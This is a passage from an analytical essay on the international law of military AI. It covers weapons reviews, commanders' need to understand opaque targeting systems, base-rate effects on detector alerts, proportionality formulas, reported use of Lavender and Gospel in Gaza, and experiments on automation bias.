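If the evidence does not extend to new conditions, the state can limit the weapon to the conditions the evidence covers. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, say one of the main uses of a review is to restrict a weapon in circumstances where it cannot comply with the law predictably and reliably. Boulanin suggests limits on how long the weapon operates, in what environment and against what types of target. Australia's official guide, which Buchan quotes, lets a reviewer find a weapon "generally lawful" subject to a list of considerations for its use.

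Restricting a system to the conditions it was tested in works well for a gun that defends a ship at sea. The reviewer can describe those conditions briefly, the crew can easily tell whether they apply, and little else varies. It works less well for the truck detector. A restriction to "desert, in daylight" covers the conditions the reviewer thought of, but the network may depend on something else, such as the height of the camera or the paint on the test trucks. A restriction can replace an explanation only when it also holds constant the factors that nobody has identified.

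Tight restrictions also remove much of the reason for using AI. According to *Algorithmic fog of war*, armed forces turn to opaque models for tasks and environments too complex and changeable for programmers to describe in rules. A weapon for a crowded city is likely to be hard to explain and hard to confine to tested conditions. The argument from premises is close to correct in practice for such systems, even though it fails as a general rule.

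Direct human control, another of Buchan's conditions, does not change the environment but adds a person who can refuse. The safety this provides depends on whether that person can recognise the system's mistakes in time.

### Explanations that mislead the reviewer

Demanding explanations is also risky because the tools that produce them can be unreliable, as the watermark and random-weight experiments showed. A reviewer who received a neat outline of the truck from one of the failing saliency methods might approve the vehicle for farmland because of a picture that contains almost no information about the network. Without that picture, the reviewer might have asked for more trials.

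*Algorithmic fog of war*, which argues for more transparency in military AI, accepts that explanations must be accurate as well as persuasive. Explanation tools are unreliable. This does not make an unexplained system safer, but it does affect how a reviewer should use the tools. If a saliency map highlights the road under a truck, the testers should change the road and see what happens. The test result then goes into the review as evidence, while the map only suggests what to test. Even a tool that is often wrong can be useful in this way, since a false alarm only leads to some extra trials. The danger is in treating a reassuring map as a reason to run fewer trials.

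*Algorithmic fog of war* compares an explanation to the working that students show in an exam, which lets the examiner see whether they understood the question or got the answer some other way. The best time to check a system's explanations is during development, when engineers who find a shortcut can still retrain the model. A reviewer who finds one in a finished product can only restrict or refuse it.

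### Whether software that only recommends needs a review

All of this applies only if a review takes place, which is uncertain for decision support systems because Article 36 does not define the weapons, means and methods of warfare it covers.

Buchan argues that many such systems are means of warfare, a legal term for equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Boulanin writes that, by this test, a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information used in targeting. Buchan applies the test to the Gospel system and to two others that Israel has used in Gaza. According to the press reports he cites, Lavender marks suspected members of armed groups, including low-ranking ones, as potential targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks such people to their homes. He considers all three subject to review even though people make the final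 decisions. He excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate, though this distinction may be hard to maintain if the same map is later used to guide a bomb.

Buchan cites Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders (2023) in support. He also cites the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, who thinks it is enough that these systems are at least methods of warfare, meaning ways a force uses its weapons and equipment.

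The United States reviews only "weapons or weapon systems", not means and methods more generally. A 1979 US Army regulation limits a weapon system to the weapon itself and the components that directly cause injury or damage. The Netherlands and Switzerland take a broader view, holding that a targeting sensor installed as a critical part of a missile system belongs in that system's review. Buchan treats the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as a weapon because it detects and intercepts rockets in one unbroken chain. With Gospel, analysts and officers act between the software and the bomb, so a state that followed the American approach might never review it as a weapon.

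Goussac and Liivoja try to avoid the problem of definitions by relying on Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and ensure respect" for the law. They argue that a state which fields military AI without checking whether it can be used lawfully has not taken a reasonable step to prevent violations. This duty also binds the United States and Israel, is not limited to weapons, and continues after a system enters service. Buchan agrees that it requires a review before fielding but considers it narrower than Article 36, which also applies during study and development and requires states to check the weapon against all their international obligations.

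States could ask what a system does instead of what to call it. Sari and Evans (2026) observe in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that software for maintenance schedules is unlikely to raise any question under international humanitarian law, while software that nominates targets almost certainly will. They also separate factual from legal determinations. Whether an object is a certain type of truck is a factual question, and testers can check the software's answer against photographs whose contents they know. Whether that truck is a military objective is a legal question that depends on what the truck is being used for that day, so a fixed set of test photographs cannot contain the right answer. A reviewer should therefore be much warier of test scores for software that makes legal determinations.

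Forecasting is also different for decision support, because the outcome depends on people as well as software. If 5% of a tool's recommendations are wrong, 1% of its recommendations lead to wrongful strikes when analysts catch four out of five errors, and 5% do when analysts approve everything. A reviewer cannot know which figure to expect if the trials cover only the software.

A reviewer can identify some legal risks without knowing how the algorithm works. In Buchan's view, the reviewer of Where's Daddy? must warn commanders that a tool for finding people at home creates a clear risk of excessive civilian harm. The reviewer should also require them to estimate that harm carefully before each attack and to consider waiting or using a smaller munition. These conclusions follow from the tool's purpose, and knowing how it works would not change them.

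### Updates and learning in service

A review covers the system as the reviewer saw it, but the software can change afterwards. Buchan argues that AI weapons do not need continuous review and would require another review only after a material change. Australia's 2024 guide instead extends the review of autonomous weapons across the system's whole life, including its time in service. Britain's position, as Buchan quotes it, is between these two, with a further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

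For most equipment the difference is small, because engineers can tell from the drawings that a change such as a lighter airframe does not affect what a drone attacks. But retraining can alter weights throughout a neural network, and nobody can tell from the new weights whether the system now treats buses differently. Someone has to test it to find out, and testing is a large part of a review. Buchan's standard therefore presupposes a check after every update, if only to establish whether the change was material.

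Australia's approach avoids this difficulty but could be very expensive. The 300 clean trials apply only to the version tested. An army that updated the vehicle's software every month and wanted to re-establish the 1% bound each time would need 3,600 clean trials a year. As a compromise, engineers might rerun a fixed set of tests after each update, with lawyers stepping in only if the results or the intended use moved outside limits set in advance. That would be workable, but these tests could not reveal new failures in conditions they did not include.

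Vestner and Borgesano look to cyber weapons, which need frequent modification, for guidance. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, calls for a new review after "significant changes" but not after minor ones that leave operational effects unchanged. Vestner and Borgesano admit the boundary is hard to define in practice. They also propose a model for AI based on Germany's practice of reviewing cyber tools while planning operations, which would speed up reviews. However, Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field would have the technical knowledge to review complex AI, or access to people who have it.

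Goussac and Liivoja note that armed forces increasingly obtain AI as a service, which the supplier updates and retrains while it is in use. This complicates weapons reviews because the supplier may decide when the system changes, and the state can review a change only if it knows about it.

Weapons that learn during an operation have no stable version to review. The simplest remedy is to freeze the model before each operation and treat anything it learns afterwards as an update. A state that does not do this would have to show that the learning cannot take the weapon outside the limits within which it was found lawful, which is much harder than showing how one fixed model behaves.

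### Who conducts reviews, and with whose data

Most states have no weapons reviewers to answer these questions. In 2015 Boulanin found that only 12 to 15 of the Protocol's 174 parties were known to have a review mechanism, and the later estimate of fewer than 20 suggests little progress. The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) reports that fourteen states met in a forum in 2015 to compare their procedures. Boulanin offers several reasons why other states do not review weapons. Some governments may not know of the duty or may lack the money and expertise. Others have no arms industry and trust the countries that sell them weapons to have checked already, although Article 36 does not allow a buyer to rely on the seller's review.

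Even established reviewers may have limited powers. Boulanin reported in 2015 that Sweden's review body, founded in 1974, was independent of the government and assessed two or three projects a year. Swedish agencies had to report all their weapon projects to it, but its decisions were not legally binding. Germany's steering group, formed in 2005, was part of the defence ministry and issued recommendations. In either country, a reviewer who thought a system could not be approved without an explanation could only advise against it.

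Because of the secrecy around reviews, outsiders can seldom tell whether a reviewer has ever refused a system because nobody could explain it. Sweden is a partial exception because the public can request unclassified documents. Goussac and Liivoja propose that states disclose how they conduct reviews, when in a system's life they conduct them, and which standards they apply, without disclosing the results. This would build some confidence while there is no international inspection regime for military AI. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also calls for common good practices on testing and legal reviews.

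Reviewers also depend heavily on the companies that build the systems. The developer knows what the training data contained and where the model failed in tests, but may withhold this information to protect trade secrets or for fear of liability. Few government lawyers could interpret all of it. States can run their own tests, but Boulanin warns that these are expensive, and more so for complex weapons. The United States has sent military advisers to manufacturers to make sure that their tests meet the agreed standard.

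Sari and Evans point out that the law of armed conflict does not require developers to make their products compliant. They fear that Britain's Ministry of Defence could end up with a finished system that raises serious legal problems, and have to choose between an expensive redesign and the risk of breaking the law. They blame this partly on thin guidance. One section of the ministry's main directive on AI has nearly 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law.

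This dependence means that a system may be unexplained either because nobody knows why the model behaves as it does, or because the developer has information that the reviewer lacks, for example that nearly all the training images came from one desert. A state can remedy the second problem when it buys the system, by requiring in the contract a description of the training data, the full test records including failures, and notice of every update. For the truck detector, the description of the training data alone might lead a reviewer to ask for trials on farmland.

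## What a commander must understand to judge distinction and proportionality

A weapons reviewer assesses how a system will behave in normal use, whereas a commander must decide whether an attack at a particular place and time is lawful. The ICRC argues that commanders cannot do this without understanding the system. They may not leave that judgement to a machine, so they must themselves anticipate what the weapon will strike and what will happen to the people nearby. In the ICRC's view, that requires knowing the weapon's sensors, its target profile, how it can err or malfunction, and how it reacts to enemy deception and countermeasures. Commanders who lack this knowledge cannot anticipate what the weapon will hit, so their attack is indiscriminate even if the weapon passed its review.

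The ICRC gives two examples of indiscriminate attacks with an autonomous weapon. In the first, a commander activates the weapon against troop carriers on a road where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. In the second, a commander activates the weapon without knowing whether anything other than military vehicles could trigger it. The commander's ignorance makes the second attack unlawful even if the weapon hits only military vehicles.

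The ICRC compares this knowledge to what commanders need to know about guided bombs. A GPS-guided bomb steers by satellite signals, so an enemy can divert it with false signals, but smoke does not affect it. A laser-guided bomb follows the reflection of a laser beam from the target, which smoke can block. A commander who knows this can choose the right bomb for a smoky day near a hospital without being able to build either guidance system. The comparison therefore supports requiring a functional understanding of a neural network, including which conditions can make it fail. It does not show that commanders need to know how the network reaches its outputs.

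The ICRC's proposed treaty rule fits this reading. It would ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot understand, predict and explain well enough for the user to be reasonably satisfied that the attack will not be indiscriminate. The amount of explanation needed would then depend on the attack.

### Judging a strike before the target is known

Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins when a person activates the weapon, because nobody makes a decision after that. Another view is that it begins only when something triggers a strike. If the ICRC is right, a commander who launches a drone at noon to circle for six hours must judge at noon any strike it might make at six.

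That is feasible for some targets. An enemy submarine is always a military objective, and its sonar signature is unlike a merchant ship's. It is much harder with people. A sensor may be unable to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to raise it. In another of the ICRC's examples, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is a lawful target while stealing them for the enemy, but not if the motive is personal gain.

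Even a perfect explanation of the system would not solve these problems, because its sensors do not record motives. Understanding the weapon would still help a commander comply with the law, because the commander would know that it cannot tell the two thieves apart and so should not be used against them.

A similar argument applies to decision support systems, which the ICRC's paper does not cover. An officer who approves a recommendation without knowing how often, or in what circumstances, such recommendations are wrong has little more idea of what the bomb will hit than someone who fires without seeing the target. Unlike that person, the officer can still look at the target before approving the strike.

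### Analysts and dogs

Armies already rely on judgements that they cannot inspect. When a detection dog sits beside a patch of road, nobody can find out which smell prompted it, but the handler knows how often the dog is right and that it becomes less reliable when tired. A general who acts on an analyst's report cannot directly observe the analyst's thinking either. If relying on such judgements always counted as firing blindly, armies could hardly attack at all.

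*I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) discusses explainable AI alongside the limits of human deliberation. It opens by quoting Liz O'Sullivan, who left her technology company in protest at its work. She insists that when people ask why an autonomous weapon killed someone, "the complete lack of an answer simply will not do".

The dog shows that a good track record can justify reliance on an opaque judgement. Its task is narrow, though, and a false alarm usually leads only to some unnecessary digging. The analyst is a better comparison for software that proposes targets, and a commander can ask her how she knows. She may be wrong about her own reasoning, because people often give confident but mistaken accounts of what influenced them (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). But her answer will usually contain something that others can check. If she says "two men loaded a mortar into that van at ten o'clock", the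 commander can look at the footage from that time.

A commander cannot check a recommendation that comes with only a score of 0.93. Software could link each recommendation to the images, intercepted calls and times it was based on, even if nobody could say how the network had weighed them. Much of what commanders get from questioning an analyst is evidence of this kind.

Machines' errors are also more uniform than analysts' errors. Unlike two hundred analysts, who will make many different mistakes, two hundred copies of the same network will all make the same mistake when given the same unfamiliar input. A commander who is used to occasional bad reports may not be prepared to receive them for a whole day.

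### The reasonable commander

Courts have judged commanders by what they could know at the time. In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic, retreating through northern Norway, ordered the destruction of houses and other property because he wrongly believed that Soviet forces were close behind him. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one, because it judged his decision on the situation as it had appeared to him. Lawyers call this standard the Rendulic rule.

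The Yugoslavia tribunal set a similar test in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. For proportionality, it asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. For distinction, it asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant.

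Neither test requires a commander to be certain or to know how a weapon works internally. *Algorithmic fog of war*, by Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers, observes that the law does not penalise attackers who act rationally and in good faith but suffer bad luck or make a reasonable mistake. However, Rendulic had grounds for his mistaken belief. A commander who never asked how often a targeting tool is wrong has no comparable grounds for trusting it. The standard excuses reasonable errors, and an error that comes from ignoring available information is not reasonable.

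This standard sounds more lenient than the ICRC's demand that users ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful. No weapon could meet that demand if it were taken literally, since artillery shells sometimes go astray. But the ICRC requires users to account only for changes that are relevant and reasonably foreseeable, which brings the two standards closer. The remaining dispute is over what a commander can foresee about an opaque system. If nobody has tested a detector on farmland, a commander can foresee that it may fail there, but not how.

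The duty to take feasible precautions may require more. If a tool displays the sources behind each recommendation and reading them takes two minutes, a commander with an hour to spare should read them. If the tool does not display them, the commander cannot be blamed for not reading them, but the force may be at fault for choosing that tool. The ICRC similarly says that the duty to minimise civilian harm may sometimes require a force to choose an autonomous weapon that people can quickly deactivate, or even a weapon that is not autonomous.

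By the same reasoning, a force with two equally accurate targeting tools should use the one whose recommendations people can check. The choice is harder if that tool is less accurate.

### How often an alert is right

Suppose a detector monitors a road used by 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. It flags 95% of military vehicles (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of civilian ones unflagged (its specificity). It therefore flags 19 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones (5% of 980), so only 19 of its 68 alerts, or about 28%, are correct.

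In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *b* the base rate, meaning the share of all vehicles that are military, then

$$P(\text{military} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.28$$

The same detector gives very different results on different roads:

| Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
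|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 200 | 800 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 20 | 980 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 | 1,980 | 19 | 99 | 16% |

A developer can truthfully report that 95% of the detector's alerts were correct in a test with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles. If a commander applies that figure to a road where only 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, he or she will badly overestimate the share of alerts that are correct. For 95% of alerts to be correct there, the detector could flag only one of the 980 civilian vehicles, a specificity of about 99.9%.

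The last row of the table shows that if an evacuation put another 1,000 civilian cars on the road, the share of alerts that are right would fall to 16%, even though the detector had not changed. A commander could understand the network completely and still not know about the evacuation.

A poor detector may be good enough where there are no civilians or civilian objects, because it cannot mistake them for targets. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers note that an AI weapon with very low specificity is not necessarily indiscriminate if its designers intend it to operate underwater.

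On the road with 20 military vehicles, a commander who fired at every alert would hit 19 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones. The law sets no minimum probability, but it is hard to see how a commander who knew these figures could reasonably believe that any particular flagged vehicle was military. An alert is still a useful reason to look again, because a flagged vehicle is 14 times as likely to be military as one picked at random.

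Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates then examines the 68 flagged vehicles, and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. It would confirm about 18 of the 19 military vehicles and wrongly confirm two or three of the 49 civilian ones, so about 88% of the confirmed alerts would be right. An analyst who looks at the original photograph may catch far fewer of the detector's mistakes, because a canvas cover that misled the detector may mislead the analyst too.

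### What an explanation of one alert adds

Suppose the detector also highlights the part of the picture that contributed most to each alert. In trials, it highlights the ground in 40 of the 49 false alarms but only four of the 19 correct alerts, and the vehicle in all the rest. When it highlights the ground, the alert is therefore correct only 9% of the time (4 out of 44), compared with 63% (15 out of 24) when it highlights the vehicle. The highlighting gives the commander important information about each alert, but a 63% chance of being correct still does not justify firing without another check.

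If the tool instead highlights the vehicle in nearly all alerts, whether they are right or wrong, the probability stays at about 28%, but the commander may feel more confident for no good reason. The watermark experiment suggests this is a realistic worry.

An explanation of one alert therefore improves on the general rate only if explanations of correct alerts tend to differ from explanations of false alarms. Someone has to measure that difference, so an explanation tool needs its own performance data.

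Explanations can also help just by showing people where to look. If the tool highlights a long object on a van's roof, an analyst can zoom in, find that it is a ladder, and reject the alert for that reason.

Third, explanations can warn a commander that the measured rates no longer apply. If the trials took place in summer and every alert one morning highlights snow, the commander has good reason to stop relying on the 28%. Performance data may be enough as long as the detector, the conditions and the traffic stay close to what the data cover. Explanations are most useful when they show that one of these has changed. Experiments would have to test whether people under pressure notice such signs.

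### How much explanation lawyers ask for

*Algorithmic fog of war* argues that explanations are needed mainly before deployment. Commanders cannot trace how an algorithm works while lives are at stake unless they have advanced technical knowledge or an expert at hand, so demanding this of them would probably be neither reasonable nor efficient. They need a reasonable understanding of how the system will behave in the specific situation, including how the number and allegiance of nearby people and vehicles (friendly, hostile or neutral) might affect its performance. Developers and reviewers can provide this through warnings and simple rules for use.

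The same article cites a case where nobody passed on those warnings. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. A later inquiry found that people had paid too little attention to finding the system's weaknesses during design, so its operators did not know about them either. A warning about the conditions in which the system misidentified aircraft might have helped the crews more than an explanation of its code.

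Scott Sullivan's *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024) calls on armed forces to give explainability a higher priority again, and cites Israel's Gospel system as an example of how quickly AI is entering targeting. Some engineers already treat explainability as a condition of use. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* describes a study that rejected two AI methods for targeting because they could not justify the targets they proposed. One was the random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees.

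Rejecting a method on this ground can put civilians at greater risk. If the more readable replacement lowered specificity from 95% to 94% on the road with 20 military vehicles, it would add about ten false alarms. The replacement would protect civilians better only if its explanations helped people catch more than ten false alarms they would otherwise have missed.

Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, puts more weight on limits that people set in advance. *Algorithmic fog of war* cites him among the writers who judge a weapon's lawfulness by the environment its designers intend it for. In 2013 he and Jeffrey Thurnher, both American military lawyers, argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves. They doubted that machines would soon assess military advantage well, but suggested that people could set conservative limits on civilian harm for a weapon to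 apply.

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Dorsey (2025) warns that systems that rapidly present their outputs as statistically optimal discourage commanders from thinking critically about those outputs. Commanders may accept the advice without checking it and, over time, lose the skill of judging for themselves. Dorsey draws on the work of Taylor Woodcock, who studies how such systems affect legal reasoning in armed forces.

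The disagreement is partly about why commanders need understanding. If they need it to forecast effects, good performance data and clear limits may be enough, as *Algorithmic fog of war* and Schmitt suggest. Dorsey would not be satisfied with an accurate forecast if the commander had stopped making the legal judgement. Better explanations might not satisfy her either, since a persuasive one could make it easier for the commander to stop thinking.

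### Estimating harm and weighing it

The difference matters most for proportionality, because estimating the harm and the advantage is prediction, but deciding whether the harm would be excessive is not.

Software can help to estimate harm. In a simple model, the expected number of civilian deaths is the sum, over everyone who might be present, of the chance that the person is there multiplied by the chance that the attack would kill them:

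$$E[\text{deaths}] = \sum_i P(\text{present}_i) \times P(\text{killed}_i \mid \text{present}_i)$$

Suppose 20 civilians live in a building, and a bomb would kill half of those inside. If each resident is 90% likely to be at home at night and 30% likely at noon, the expected number of deaths is nine at night and three at noon. Investigators can compare such estimates with what happened and correct the model that produced them.

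An explanation is useful here because it shows the commander what the estimate assumes. A commander who knows that the model used last month's population data can ask about new arrivals. If 20 displaced relatives have moved in since the data were collected, and they keep the same hours as the residents, the expected deaths at night are 18. The ICRC also counts reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of damaging essential civilian infrastructure. A model of deaths in one building leaves out this harm.

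Military advantage is harder to estimate because it depends on the wider plan. Destroying a bridge may be very valuable the night before an enemy column crosses it and nearly worthless the day after. Several states say attackers should assess the advantage of an attack as a whole and not only of its separate parts. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as those on several radars in an operation against a single air defence system. Otherwise, it wants the advantage of each strike assessed separately. Someone has to decide which strikes belong together before any software can compare advantage with harm.

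The final comparison of military advantage with civilian harm is a value judgement, so more data about the building would not settle a disagreement over how to weigh them. In 2000 a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing campaign observed that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to give the two the same relative values. It suggested using the values of a "reasonable military commander", but recognised that commanders would sometimes disagree in close cases too.

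Kwik and colleagues nevertheless show how a machine could apply the rule. Let *IH* be the incidental harm an attack would cause, *MA* its military advantage and *p* the highest acceptable ratio between them. The attack passes if

$$\frac{IH}{MA} \le p$$

Kwik and colleagues describe a design in which people would rate many possible outcomes by how far each served values such as military advantage and the protection of civilian life. A model would learn to predict those ratings, and explicit rules would then apply the legal tests. Kwik and colleagues accept that human commanders do not put numbers on these values. They present the design as an exploration and do not say whether anyone could build it.

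Suppose the harm from destroying a bridge is rated 3, its military advantage 8, and *p* is 0.5. The ratio of harm to advantage is 0.375, which is below *p*, so the attack passes. If the advantage is rated 5 instead, the ratio is 0.6 and the attack fails. Anyone can follow this calculation without knowing whether 8 is the right rating for the bridge or 0.5 the right value for *p*. Choosing those numbers is the whole value judgement, and an explanation of the software cannot justify them.

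The formula also relies on the ratios between ratings, which the people who gave them may not have intended to be exact. Someone who rates one target 8 and another 4 may mean only that the first is clearly more important, but the formula allows twice as much civilian harm for it. Kwik and colleagues' rule for minimising harm has a similar problem because it selects the attack with the least harm per unit of advantage. It therefore selects an attack with harm 2 and advantage 10 over one with harm 1 and advantage 4, although the first does twice as much harm. A commander might sometimes be right to choose the more harmful attack, but would have to explain why the extra advantage was needed.

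Dorsey and Woodcock regard proportionality as a qualitative judgement that depends on context, so they would object even to a formula that everyone could read. In their view, making such a system more explainable would not make it more lawful. But a written value of *p* is open to criticism in a way that a commander's intuition is not, because a parliament or a court could ask why the value was 0.5.

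The United States and some allies have already used numbers in this way, by setting non-combatant casualty cut-off values. A commander could authorise a strike without higher approval if the expected number of civilian deaths was below the value. Such a value can be used just to determine who makes the decision, leaving that person to weigh the harm. Dorsey fears that the value replaces that weighing, because people adjust their judgement around the first figure they see. American doctrine had dropped these values by 2018.

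A numerical limit is safer if it can only stop attacks. A limit of two expected civilian deaths may block some lawful strikes, but it does not authorise a strike expected to kill one civilian. Someone still has to decide whether that death would be excessive. The limit also goes out of date as the military situation changes, so Schmitt and Thurnher's proposal depends on people to revise the limit.

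### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

According to the Lieber Institute article, Israeli officials credited Israel's Gospel system with a large increase in the number of sites they could target in Gaza, from 50 a year. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, put the new figure at 100 a day. At that rate, a team that spent one hour checking each target would need 100 hours to check each day's targets.

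The most detailed claims about Lavender come from an investigation that the journalist Yuval Abraham published in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Early in the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found that about 90% were correctly linked to Hamas. The officers said the army then allowed them to rely on Lavender's lists without independently checking why the system had selected a person. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

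The 90% figure is the share of selections that were correct, so it already reflects the base rate, unlike sensitivity or specificity. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The army did not need an explanation of the model to know this. According to the officers, it had performance data and went ahead even though about one in ten selections was wrong, so the main legal question is whether it did everything feasible to find the mistakes.

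Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working 40 hours a week would need a little over nine weeks. Whether that was feasible depends on how many analysts were available and how urgent the strikes were. Checking only the target's sex would catch few errors. If one in five of the wrongly marked people were women, removing them would lower the error rate from 10% to about 8%.

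What staff counted as a correct selection also matters. A link to Hamas does not by itself make someone a lawful target, since Hamas also ran Gaza's civilian government. Abraham's sources said the definition of an operative varied, and that the system picked out police and civil defence workers when the definition was broad. An officer who knew only the 90% figure would not know what it measured or whether it still applied. Knowing these things is functional understanding of the target profile, which an officer could have had without any insight into the model's weights.

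The officers said that the army at times allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and more than 100 for a senior commander. Dorsey quotes one who said that anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the previous year or two could be bombed without special permission, even if the strike would kill 20 civilians. This source said that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". If that is accurate, a fixed allowance had replaced the judgement that each attack requires. Some officers also described strikes on homes that the intended target had already left. The ICRC holds that attackers must use timely information and keep collecting it until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack.

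The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked. It said analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful, and commanders assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

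The military described its procedures, while the officers described what they said happened in practice. Outsiders do not have the records to establish what happened. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of Lavender's scores would not show how officers used them. To find that out, investigators would need to know how long each officer spent on a target, which intelligence they opened, and how many recommendations they rejected.

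## Whether explanations improve human judgement of machine advice

Lawyers who call for explainable systems mostly assume that explanations do more to help people judge a machine's advice than to mislead them. Researchers have tested this in many experiments, though rarely with soldiers.

In a typical experiment, people make decisions with advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong, and only some of them see an explanation. They may follow wrong advice, which psychologists call automation bias if they didn't check it adequately. They may also reject correct advice, which is called algorithm aversion if they did so because they distrust the machine. If an explanation makes people more likely to accept any advice, they reject correct advice less often but follow wrong advice more often. An explanation improves their judgement only if it widens the gap between how often they follow correct advice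 and how often they follow wrong advice.

### Experiments up to 2021

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and to answer questions from a law school admission test. They chose AI systems about as accurate as the workers. Workers who saw the AI's advice and its confidence did better than either the workers or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve results further, but made workers more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

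Readable models had problems too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 participants, most of whom estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw the whole formula and others saw only its answer. People who saw a formula with two factors were best at predicting its answers. However, people who could see the formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes, such as an inflated price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload, and the disadvantage largely disappeared when participants were told that an apartment was unusual. A readable model may therefore help a weapons reviewer but still distract an operator.

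From 2017 to 2021, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme on explainable AI to develop models that users could understand and trust to the right degree, for tasks such as analysing images and supervising autonomous vehicles. Eleven research teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems with explanations, but performed better with them only when the task was hard enough for help to matter and the explanation was not too demanding to read. Some teams found explanations most useful when the AI was wrong, contrary to what Bansal and colleagues found. The legal argument depends on explanations helping in such cases.

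### When explanations help people catch errors

Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a way to reconcile these results in 2023. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard and checking the advice with the explanation was much easier than solving the maze unaided. If checking the explanation takes as much work as the task itself, people tend to skip both and accept the answer.

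Studies of language models fit this account fairly well. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Explanations supporting an answer made people rely on it more, whether or not it was correct. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give the reader something to check. The finding about sources supports linking targeting recommendations to their sources, provided officers have time to open them.

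Fluent prose alone may lead people to follow wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations written by a language model raised reliance, but much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy barely changed. The breakdown into right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

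*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives the clearest figures, from an experiment in which the AI was right 75% of the time. People followed its correct advice in 67.8% of cases with one interface and 77.4% with a richer one. They also followed its wrong advice more often with the richer interface, in 64.6% of cases compared with 56.2%. The gap between following right and wrong advice therefore hardly changed, at 11.6 percentage points with the first interface and 12.8 with the richer one.

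The richer interface still raised the share of correct decisions from about 62% to 67%, because most of the advice was right. Its effect in targeting would depend on how often the alerts are right. If people behaved like these participants, the richer interface would lower overall accuracy whenever less than about 47% of the advice was right. On the road where a detector flagged 19 military and 49 civilian vehicles, they would approve about two more strikes on military vehicles with the richer interface, and about four more on civilian ones.

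Some evidence points the other way. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier work in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong, and people questioned its decision more when a visual and a written explanation conflicted. When both explanations were wrong, they could doubly mislead people. Later research has therefore qualified Bansal and colleagues' finding without overturning it. Explanations often raise acceptance of bad advice, but some kinds reduce it when they expose an error that the user can check.

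### Experiments with military participants

Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested automation bias, but not the effect of explanations, on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, then received advice and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew more.

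In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft by the shape of its wings and tail. In the easier rounds, where they could check the answer by eye, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background.

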